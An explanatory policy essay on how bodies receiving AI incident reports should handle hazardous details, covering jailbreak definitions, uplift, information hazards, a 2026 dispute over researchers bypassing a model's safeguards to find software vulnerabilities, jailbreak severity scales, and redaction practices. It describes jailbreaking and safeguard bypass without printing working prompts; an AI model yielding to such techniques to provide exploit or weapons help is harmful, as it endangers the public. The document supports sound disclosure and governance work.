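# Handling hazardous technical details in confidential AI incident reports

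## What makes an AI incident report hazardous?

An AI incident report is a formal account of an AI failure, a misuse of an AI system or a near miss, sent to a body outside the team where it happened, such as a government agency, an industry forum or an independent organisation. Aviation, nuclear power and healthcare have long had reporting systems, because an industry that knows about its accidents and near misses can act on them. AI adopted the practice later. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare with the European one in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

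An AI incident report can be hazardous because it has to describe what went wrong in enough detail for someone to learn from it. If a model explained something about a weapon or a tester got past its safeguards, a full account includes the explanation or the method used. The receiving body then holds material that could do damage if it leaked, and each copy it passes on makes a leak more likely.

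### Reporting, sharing and disclosure

Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that caused real-world harm, or could have but didn't (a near miss). They distinguish incidents from flaws, which are conditions inside a system that can lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. They offer this only as a working definition, and other definitions differ. Sidhu and colleagues found that most policy definitions cover only harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes near harm. Laws have their own definitions, which are mostly narrower.

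The harm an incident caused is a poor guide to how dangerous its report would be to disclose. A report on a test that harmed nobody may contain a working way to get weapons advice out of a model, while a report on a patient who died after following a chatbot's advice may contain nothing useful to an attacker. Incidents that did no harm may also make up most of the reports a receiving body sees, if AI reporting resembles medical reporting. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm.

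Incident reporting is different from information sharing, though the two are easy to confuse. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, defines reporting as a formal one-way notice to a government authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. Reports to an industry forum or an independent organisation fall outside that definition but raise the same problems of secrecy. Information sharing, by contrast, is continuous, runs in many directions and depends on trust. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share certain kinds of safety information with one another, including jailbreaks, which recipients may use only for safety and security.

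The Forum wants companies to share near misses and minor events voluntarily because it thinks a broad mandate would flood regulators with unimportant reports and make companies afraid to talk to each other. This argument has some merit, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, and regulators would not hear about near misses shared only within the Forum.

Vulnerability disclosure comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product reports it mainly to the company that can fix it, and the public hears about it later. The flaw need not have caused an incident. The AI developer Anthropic takes reports of this kind for its Claude Fable 5 model through a programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. Anthropic believes that responsible public disclosure of a flaw helps defenders more than attackers. That belief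 depends heavily on the flaw being fixable.

### Jailbreaks, uplift and information hazards

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and many also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A jailbreak has to get past every safeguard that would otherwise block it.

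*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, defines a universal jailbreak as one where the same added text draws forbidden answers to many requests, perhaps in unrelated fields. A non-universal jailbreak works for one prompt or a few. "Universal" refers to the range of requests, not the range of models, so a jailbreak could be universal on one company's model and useless on a rival's, and a narrow one could work on every company's model.

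Universal jailbreaks are hard to rule out. CNAS reports that in January 2026 testers attacked an Anthropic defence for more than 1,700 hours without finding one. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

Uplift is the ability a person gains beyond what other available tools and sources already give. Anthropic illustrates why this comparison matters with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a lot. If the same jailbreak led the model to find it today, the attacker would gain nothing, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

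People can disagree about how much uplift the same jailbreak provides. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took the model offline for everyone until 1 July. While the model was offline, CNAS called the jailbreak's severity contested. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same vulnerabilities, which would mean the uplift was about zero. But Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a commercial interest in restoring access, and nobody can repeat it without the details of the Amazon report.

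Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that true information, if it spreads or might spread, will do harm or help somebody else do it. Because potential dissemination counts, an incident report can be a hazard even while it sits unread in the receiving body's archive. Bostrom leaves false information aside.

He also distinguishes several ways information can be dangerous. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics, since a capable person can work out the details from the general idea, or sometimes just from knowing that the thing is possible. An attention hazard arises when someone points to material that is already public, because an attacker has many ways to do harm and a hint about the most promising ones saves a lot of searching. In an incident report, the exact wording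 of a jailbreak is a data hazard, and the observation that a certain style of prompt works is an idea hazard. News that an agency has locked away a report creates an attention hazard by drawing attention to the report's topic.

Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, citing *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. His paper catalogues risks but does not try to weigh them against the benefits of openness, so fitting one of his categories is not by itself a reason to withhold something.

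### Protecting the reporter and containing the content

A body that receives an incident report may keep details confidential for two largely unrelated reasons. It may want to protect the person who reported the incident, or to stop dangerous content from spreading.

Reporters want protection because they fear reprisals. Wei and Heim, reviewing research on other industries, name fear of identification as a primary reason individuals stay silent. The most commonly cited model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States, run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Staff de-identify the reports, and the regulator, with some exceptions, cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. It keeps the identities of those involved secret but is meant to share the safety lessons.

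When an employee reports that her company skipped a safety test, her name must be kept confidential, but the rest of the report would not help an attacker. A security firm that finds a universal jailbreak usually wants credit, so its name can be published, but the prompt must be kept secret.

In the Fable 5 case, the technique became public before the source's identity did. US officials described the source only as a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, gave the gist of the technique because Anthropic thought the technique harmless. Within three weeks, both CNAS and Anthropic were naming Amazon as the source.

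Some reports need protection for both the reporter and the technical details, for instance when an employee reveals that her employer knows of a working universal jailbreak and has done nothing. Measures that protect one do not protect the other, so de-identification removes her name but leaves the jailbreak prompt in the report. The two protections can also conflict. Wei and Heim distinguish confidential systems, where the receiving body knows who reported, from anonymous ones, where only the reporter knows. Anonymity protects the reporter best, but it can make follow-up questions impossible, and a jailbreak report raises many of them, such as whether the jailbreak still works on the new version and whether anyone else has seen it. Confidentiality is therefore probably better for hazardous reports.

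### What the dangerous parts are

A working jailbreak prompt is the easiest item to misuse. Often anyone with an account on the affected model can try it without understanding why it works, though some jailbreaks take skilled prompting and many attempts. A fix can remove most of the hazard. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. The fix, however, covers only that technique on Anthropic's model. Variants may still work, other developers may not know about the technique, and nobody can recall old copies of a model whose files are free to download. Anthropic acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and its draft scale for grading jailbreaks allows for some that have no near-term fix.

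A model's correct answer about a chemical or biological weapon stays dangerous in an incident report even after the model is patched. Relatively few people could misuse it, since they need the intent and usually some practical skill. An answer that mixes good advice with bad helps them less, because they must already know enough to tell the two apart. The uplift may also shrink if the same knowledge becomes available elsewhere, but only because the knowledge has spread. By contrast, an output that describes a software vulnerability loses most of its value to an attacker once the software's owners have fixed it.

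Findings about dangerous capabilities, such as a test result showing that a model can help with a certain kind of attack, interest a different audience: people deciding which model to steal or jailbreak, and governments and rival companies that want to match it. A developer can restrict access to the model, but once the finding is out, others know that the capability is possible. How much this matters depends on how specific the finding is. Anthropic has announced that its Mythos 5 model, the less restricted sibling of Fable 5, beats every other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so claims that general are not secret. A list of the exact tasks on which a model succeeded, with the method used, would be more hazardous.

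Logs from AI agents (systems that take actions with software tools as well as writing text) can endanger people unconnected to the incident. If an agent comes across a password or a badly secured server during a task, its log may record it. Sidhu and colleagues want logs to capture inputs, outputs and settings so that investigators can reconstruct what happened, and they also want role-based access and audit trails for those logs. The person most likely to misuse these details is an ordinary criminal, who needs no interest in AI. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials, so it evidently expects both to surface there. The owner can easily remove the danger by changing the password or repairing the server, but has to hear about it first, and usually doesn't receive the report.

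Details of safeguards, such as what a classifier detects and where its threshold lies, are useful mainly to skilled jailbreakers. Developers already publish a fair amount of this information. Anthropic has listed the categories of request that Fable 5's classifiers should block and has explained that it sets them to refuse some harmless requests as a precaution. The precise settings are more sensitive, and remain so while the safeguard is in use. Descriptions of fixes can also be hazardous. Attackers sometimes work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it closes, and they could learn what an old classifier missed from a careful description of what the new one catches.

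### The tester's report

The running example is an invented case. A tester who works for none of the companies involved finds that one prompt pattern makes three developers' models answer biology questions they should refuse. She writes to a body that receives AI incident reports.

| Field | What she enters | Why someone might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Her name, employer and contact details | Protects her; of no use to an attacker |
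| Models affected | One model each from developers A, B and C, with versions | Shows an attacker where to try |
| Prompt | The full wording of the pattern | Works on any model without a fix |
| Transcripts | Her questions and the models' answers | May stay dangerous after every fix |
| How it was found | Her search method, step by step | Could lead others to new patterns; might also identify her |
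| State of the fix | A has blocked the pattern, B is testing a block, C has not replied | Shows which models are still open |

Standard forms do not prepare reporters to handle hazardous details. The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose asks for the reporter's name and role, dates, model and version, a description of what the system did, known safeguards, impact and suspected causes. It has no field for marking content as hazardous. A reporter with a hazardous prompt to disclose would have to put it in the free-text description, where anyone who opened the file would see it.

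Her finding also doesn't fit the definitions well. Nobody has been harmed, so a body that counts only actual harm has no reason to take the report. Wei and Heim would probably call it a flaw, and they suggest that flaws only experts can discover may need a separate channel. Ordinary vulnerability disclosure would require three separate conversations, one of them with a company that does not answer, and an industry forum reaches C only if C is a member.

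The person who elicited the transcripts is skilled at prompting but may not know whether the biology in them is right. If it is wrong, the transcripts are evidence of a broken safeguard but would be of little use to an attacker. If it is right, no change that A, B or C makes to its model will make the transcripts safe to publish.

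## How can a receiving body judge how dangerous a report is?

A receiving body has to grade a hazardous report before it can decide who may read it and how fast the developer must act. Software security has a shared scale for this, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Developers and governments had no such scale for jailbreaks when the dispute over Fable 5 broke out in June 2026. Anthropic complained afterwards that developers had no agreed standard for which findings to treat as urgent, and governments had none for when to step in. Within weeks, Anthropic proposed a severity scale and CNAS proposed a set of criteria with a procedure for applying them, both in response to what went wrong in June.

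### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. But CNAS, citing documentation Anthropic published with the model, reports that the UK institute had a jailbreak working in single exchanges within hours and in longer agent tasks within days.

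Within days of the release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon, and according to CNAS at several other companies, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Accounts differ on what happened next. CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, which implies that the company had some warning. Anthropic says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, with a letter that gave no details of the security concern. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut off both models for everybody. According to CNAS, no government had used export controls against an AI model this way before.

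On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. In the same statement, it said that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed to be the basis for the order. Anthropic therefore had something to examine, but without confirmation that this was the right report, it could neither fix the problem with confidence nor rebut the charge. According to CNAS, the administration's public case rested on the credibility of the partner that had reported the jailbreak. A credible source is good evidence that a technique works, but it doesn't show what an attacker would gain from it.

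The company also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so if one such jailbreak justifies a recall, no developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic's main defence was its comparison with other models. It had a first version by 12 June, and by 30 June it had tested more models and was also discussing the exploit code, which its first statement had left out. Anthropic reported that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. These tests covered what Amazon's researchers had shown, but they are weaker evidence about what else the technique might unlock in a model whose less restricted counterpart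 Anthropic advertises as the best in the world at this work. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those special abilities, but that is also the company's own finding.

The one outside review was by Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs the firm Luta Security. Anthropic sent her the report, and she said the company was not paying her. In passages that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog on 16 June, she concluded that the prompts worked because they were requests for defensive work, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Her view carries weight because she was one of the few people outside the dispute who had read the report. But Anthropic chose her, and her argument rests on the researchers having requested defensive work. An attacker can request defensive work too, so the argument does not settle how much Fable 5 would have helped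 one.

The standoff ended after Anthropic trained its new classifier against the reported technique. The government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, reviewed the safeguards first. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter post, credits CAISI with verifying the figure of over 99% for the new classifier, but Anthropic did not claim that CAISI had verified it.

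Nobody settled how severe the jailbreak had been. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The quoted passage does not mention the jailbreak's severity. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September, less than three months after the order, and announced that the model would let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. That was most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get.

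### How Anthropic's scale works

In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has five grades, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic still calls the scale an early draft, but the documentation for Fable 5.1 already uses its terms, reporting no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak and linking to the draft.

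A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes, including capability gain and breadth. Capability gain, Anthropic's name for uplift, is measured against scanners, public attack tools and other available models. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a human expert or significantly speeds experts up, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output scores lower because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the good answers. Breadth counts the different targets and kinds of attack the technique works on, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

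Ease of weaponisation is the effort needed to get from knowing the technique to running an attack. A prompt that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low. Skill here means skill with language models. Hacking skill belongs under capability gain, so a jailbreak can be hard to operate and still very useful to an expert hacker, or the reverse. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

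A score of 0 on capability gain ends the grading. The jailbreak is CJS-0 however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise the grader adds up the four scores and reads off a level, which serves as a floor. Graders may raise the final level above the floor but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.
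- It has no near-term fix.
- It becomes materially worse in combination with other unfixed findings.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's sample gradings, one at each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and a database attack of the sort found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

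The Log4Shell example shows how the date affects the grade. Anthropic grades three imagined jailbreaks that all lead a model to the flaw, two in December 2021 and one today. In the 2021 cases, capability gain is high. If the technique leads to Log4Shell and nothing else, breadth is 0, and the rest of the sum depends on how much skill the technique takes and how many people could get it. The grader could then go above the sum, because Anthropic lists a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to do so. In the present-day case, every scanner can find the flaw, so capability gain is 0 and the grader stops.

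A grade is valid only for the date it was assigned, and the grader needs to know what everyone else's models can do on that date. A grade of CJS-0 means only that the jailbreak adds nothing to the danger, so the output itself may still be dangerous. An unpatched server, for example, is as exposed to Log4Shell today as it was in 2021.

The scale would have narrowed the argument over the Amazon report to something the two sides could test, namely whether Fable 5 could do anything the other models could not. If Anthropic's comparison was right, capability gain was 0 and the report was informational. If a government tester had found even one such capability, the grader would have had to go on to the other axes. A fair test would give every model the same starting information, because a weaker model may recognise a flaw when someone points it to the right file and still fail to find it in a large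 body of code.

Adding the scores can rank a jailbreak that helps attackers slightly, but is broad, easy and public, above one that gives expert-level help with a single target and is known to only one person. This may be the right order for a developer deciding what to fix first, since attackers can already use the public jailbreak. But it is backwards for a receiving body deciding which details to protect, because a prompt that is already widely available online doesn't need protecting.

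### Secrecy lowers the grade

A technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, or both. Mitchell describes a middle level for techniques that a standard testing effort would find. Publishing a technique therefore raises its score, even though neither the technique nor the model has changed.

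Anthropic's scale gives a confidential report a lower grade partly because it is confidential. This makes sense for Anthropic's purpose, which is to estimate how soon a jailbreak will cause trouble. But a receiving body also has to estimate how much harm it would do by passing the report on, and the grade can be misleading for that. If staff treat a low grade as permission to circulate the report, they remove one of the reasons the grade was low.

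The simplest method is to grade each report's danger twice, once as things stand and once as if the full text were public. The receiving body can use the first grade to set the deadline for a fix and the second to decide how staff handle the document. If the two grades are the same, keeping the report secret adds little protection.

Anthropic's proposal to match its response to the grade also gives reporters a bad incentive. A researcher who tells only the developer may wait longer for a fix than one who posts the prompt online, even though the private reporter behaved better. A developer that wants private reports should probably ignore discoverability when deciding how fast to act on them.

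The "and/or" is also too generous. Read literally, it gives 0 to a fairly easy technique if the one known finder is discreet, even if a dozen other people could find it the same week. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. When jailbreaks are this easy to find, one reporter's silence is weak evidence that nobody else knows.

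Publishing what a jailbreak found can lower the grade rather than raise it. Once a software flaw is public and scanners detect it, the capability gain from finding it drops to 0, as with Log4Shell. A receiving body therefore has to assess separately how publishing the prompt and publishing the output would affect the grade.

### The CNAS criteria and other scales

CNAS published its criteria on 26 June, four days before Anthropic outlined its own. They overlap a good deal.

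| What the grader wants to know | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does an attacker gain? | Capability gain, measured against existing tools | Unlocks: from abilities already available to severe harms otherwise out of reach |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth, within cyber attacks | Universality: from one prompt to many prompts across several fields |
| How long a task does it work for? | No axis | Depth: from a single exchange to long tasks by an agent |
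| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponisation | No axis, though diffusion covers part of this |
| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion: from one sophisticated team to an openly published prompt |

The CNAS criteria apply to any field, while Anthropic's draft covers only cyber attacks. CNAS also separates a jailbreak that draws out one bad answer from one that keeps an agent working on an attack for hours, which Anthropic's axes capture only indirectly. But CNAS does not say how to score the axes or combine them, so two careful graders could agree on all four and still disagree about whether a jailbreak is serious. Publishing a jailbreak also moves it up CNAS's diffusion axis, as it does on Anthropic's discoverability axis.

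Neither scale counts how many companies' models a jailbreak works on, which is the most worrying thing about a pattern that works on three. An older scoring system does. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, publishes a formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* that gives a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

The first three terms measure how many vendors, models and subject areas the technique reaches, and fidelity measures how closely the output matches the harmful answer a tester was after. The score cannot exceed 10, so each term runs from 0 to 1. By this formula, a jailbreak that worked everywhere but produced nothing useful would score 7, while Anthropic's scale would give it 0. 0DIN limits this problem by accepting only submissions whose output reaches 70% on its tests. Fidelity still doesn't measure uplift, because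 output that perfectly reproduces information found in any library would score high on fidelity but give an attacker nothing new.

A more serious criticism of all these scales is that they ignore where the model runs. The same jailbreak matters much more on an agent with access to a company's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot. Resilient Cyber supports this criticism with the history of CVSS, which also rates a flaw in isolation. The newsletter cites research in which organisations that chose what to fix by CVSS score alone did no better than if they had picked at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now uses a decision framework based partly on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

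A receiving body mainly needs to know whether to call the developer right away and whether to keep the transcripts off the shared drive. A short list of questions may settle that better than a total score. One of the questions should be whether anyone is already using the jailbreak. Neither Anthropic nor CNAS gives actual use its own axis, although Anthropic illustrates the most severe class with a jailbreak that someone is using against power grids or banks.

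### What a scale for biology or chemistry would need

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend Anthropic's work beyond cyber attacks to other catastrophic risks. Most of the axes would need rebuilding, starting with capability gain. On the cyber scale, helping novices counts for less than helping experts, which is reasonable when the novice ends up doing what any competent hacker can already do. But in biology, a novice who can make a known weapon is already a disaster. Two thresholds that Anthropic uses for its models fit better. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic uses these thresholds to judge whole models, but they could serve as the upper steps of an uplift axis for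 jailbreaks, with CB-1 near the top.

Breadth would also change meaning, from the number of targets a jailbreak works on to the number of steps toward a single weapon that it covers. An attacker with one pathogen doesn't need a second, so a rule that gives 0 to a technique that works on one target would be dangerous. Anthropic's draft has an early form of this idea, noting that where harm takes several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them.

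A security team can test exploit code on an isolated machine, but nobody can responsibly test a weapons answer by following it, so the grade depends on expert opinion, and experts can be unsure. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but said its overall judgement of the model was much less clear than for earlier models. It again acknowledged some uncertainty with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic made those judgements after a full programme of tests, whereas a receiving body may have only two transcripts and a week to assess them.

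0DIN has tried to automate this judgment with software that scores how complete outputs are on subjects such as nerve agents and anthrax. The scoring is quick and consistent, so a receiving body could use it to decide which reports a specialist must see that day and which can wait. But because the software measures completeness, it does not show whether an answer goes beyond what a library would provide. Anyone can install it, so an attacker could, in principle, also use it to check how complete an answer is.

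Marking criteria are harder to publish for biology than for cyber attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rubrics detailed enough for a specialist to check a grade, and they point to BioTIER as a standard to draw on. But a biology rubric with that much detail begins to describe what a good weapons answer contains. A sensible compromise would be to publish the levels in general terms and show the detailed key only to graders and to the experts who hear appeals.

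A biology scale would also need to treat time differently. The uplift from a weapons answer falls only as the knowledge spreads, so a falling grade may mean the world has become more dangerous.

### Who does the grading

At present, the company that made a model usually decides how serious a flaw in it is. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. They write that developers grade reports on rubrics outsiders cannot see, and that a finding one developer puts in its top class might barely interest another. FAR.AI has personal contacts at several developers, but they have found that the companies still dispute severity and set the timetable for a fix alone. Some reports get no grade. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the developer now called SpaceXAI a universal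 jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and got an automated reply.

Developers have a reason to grade a jailbreak's severity low because they like to advertise how well their models stand up to testing, while the people who find jailbreaks have a reason to grade it high because a severe finding brings more credit and sometimes more money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave belong to the second group and say little about this bias. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic had a reason to grade low because it wanted its product back on sale, and the government had a reason to grade high because it had already acted on the assumption that the finding was grave. Amazon, whose researchers wrote the report, is now helping to draft the scale.

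Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and it would have to count the decision in published statistics, so that outsiders could see if it habitually graded low. Later they would like an independent clearinghouse to grade reports about every developer's models against one rubric. The newsletter Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies it rates. It would prefer that a standards body take over the work, ideally OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance and is already building a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, as are people from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so developers would still have a say there, alongside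 government agencies, banks and universities.

CNAS would give this job to two US government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency. Neither regulates AI developers, but the government can act against one, as the Commerce Department did in June with its export controls. CAISI is part of that department, so in a similar dispute, one part of the department would be checking evidence that another part wanted to act on. An independent clearinghouse would avoid this conflict but lack government power. An outside expert with the right to see the full file could make either arrangement more credible.

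### What a standing procedure would have changed

The core of CNAS's proposal is a procedure that runs the same way every time. CAISI and the NSA would:

1. take in newly reported jailbreaks;
2. reproduce the attack and its variants;
3. test it on models across the industry;
4. assess its severity on the four axes;
5. coordinate what the rest of the government learns;
6. authorise public disclosure in a form that minimises the security risk.

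The government would then match its response to the assessment. It could have the developer patch the jailbreak or, in more serious cases, ask for a broader overhaul of the safeguards, limit access to verified users or cut off public access. It could also protect the likely targets instead of restricting the model, for example by helping to secure systems that a new attack might hit. CNAS also wants the two agencies to meet developers monthly, so that they know whether attackers or defenders have the advantage when a report comes in.

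In June, the most valuable step would have been to test whether other models had the same level of capability. Anthropic says that by the evening of the order it had confirmed that they did, so the test apparently took days at most. CAISI could evidently do this sort of work, since it tested Fable 5's safeguards before the controls were lifted. If government testers had run the comparison before the order and got Anthropic's result, the case for cutting off a model with hundreds of millions of users would have been very weak. A different result would have given the government evidence that Anthropic could not dismiss as hearsay.

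Reproducing the variants matters almost as much, because it addresses the stronger version of the government's worry, that a technique that yields minor flaws today might yield serious ones with some adjustment. Anthropic's published comparison covered only the vulnerabilities in the report. A team that spent two days trying to extend the technique would have learned whether the worry was justified.

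It is not clear that CNAS's procedure would have resolved Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence, because nothing in its list requires the government to show the developer its evidence. Item 5 concerns sharing inside the government, and the monthly meetings are about general trends. A receiving body that wants a jailbreak fixed has to give the developer the technique in writing, and it is hard to think of a security reason to withhold it from the one company that can block it. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to take part in a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Executive Order 14409 had set up ten days before the directive. Those commitments don't address the gap in June, which was in what the government shared with the company.

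CNAS also gives no deadlines. The model stays available during testing, so if the jailbreak is as bad as feared, the public remains exposed until the tests end. An official who believed the early reports might still have preferred to act before the tests were finished. The procedure would at least need a temporary measure, such as asking the developer to block the technique during testing, and a date by which the government must either produce an assessment or lift the restriction. If simple methods really turn up dozens of universal jailbreaks, the two agencies could not fully investigate each one and would need a quick way to sort them first.

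Staff can easily try to reproduce the tester's findings about the three developers' models. They can check whether the pattern still works on the models from B and C, confirm that A's block holds, and try the pattern on other companies' models. They can also ask ordinary models the same biology questions without a jailbreak to see whether the answers were available anyway. These checks are not enough to grade the report on any of the scales above, because the grade depends on whether the biology in the transcripts is right and useful, which takes a specialist to judge. Until a specialist has read the transcripts, the body has to guess, and it should keep the provisional grade high. A guess that is too high makes a few people wait some days for details they could have had at once, but one that is too low could lead the body to send out transcripts it cannot get back.

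## What should be removed from a report before it is shared or counted?

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has decades of practice at removing details from reports before sharing or counting them. It took in about 2,040 reports a week in 2023, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. But NASA removes details only to protect people, which isn't enough for a jailbreak report.

### How NASA processes an aviation report

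Reports arrive online or by post. Staff stamp each one with the date and time, and two analysts read it within five working days. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they remove the identifying details and send an alert to whoever can fix the problem. One alert in 2023 concerned taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. It named the airport because the markings could not have been fixed otherwise, and the airport replied that it would enlarge and move a painted X.

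NASA records a broad category for every report but fully analyses only some. *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), put the share of reports that reach the public database at about 7%. Staff combine reports of the same event into one record, which an analyst codes with standard terms. The analyst may also phone the reporter to clarify details and add the answers to the record.

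NASA can phone the reporter because the top of the form, called the ID strip, has their name and contact details. After the analysis, NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Staff then check the coding, put the record in the database and destroy the paper and electronic versions of the original report.

De-identification covers much more than the name. NASA deletes anything that might help establish who filed a report or who else was involved, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. "ZZZ" stands in for the airport, and the FAA's *Data Dictionary* gives only the year and month of the event. NASA (2021) describes de-identification as case-by-case work that needs operational expertise, and all its analysts have at least ten years' experience in the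 field. Someone who had never flown might delete the detail that explains the mistake and keep one that identifies the airport.

NASA tells people not to report accidents or crimes to ASRS. If such a report arrives anyway, staff forward it with the names still attached. Accident reports go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and crime reports go to the FAA and the Justice Department. An AI receiving body would need a similar rule and would have to announce it in advance. Otherwise, a user who reported that a friend was using a jailbreak to plan an attack might not know that her own name would go to the police.

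### Why de-identification leaves the hazard in place

NASA's *ASRS Database Online* publishes the reporters' own narratives with identifying details removed, and calls them an exceptionally rich source for research and training. NASA can publish them because a pilot's story about misreading a chart is usually harmless once nobody can identify the pilot.

If NASA's staff handled the tester's report about the three developers' models in the same way, they would delete her name and employer, shorten the date to the month and replace the names of A, B and C with a placeholder. They would put the prompt and transcripts in the public database intact, since neither identifies anybody. The placeholder wouldn't help much, because there are only a handful of leading AI developers and an attacker could try the prompt on all their models in an afternoon. "ZZZ" hides a location well because the United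 States has thousands of airports.

De-identification can also remove information that AI investigators need. The exact model version might help identify a tester with early access, but nobody can reproduce the result without it. NASA faces a similar choice with aircraft, and publishes the make and model because the lesson often depends on them.

### Four levels of detail

The simplest way to redact is field by field. The body can remove the tester's name from almost every copy, because hardly anyone needs it to fix a model. It can remove the transcripts from every copy except those for people who must judge the biology or repair the safeguard. The prompt is harder to redact because it is both the most dangerous field and the most informative. The body can replace it with a description and choose how general that description is.

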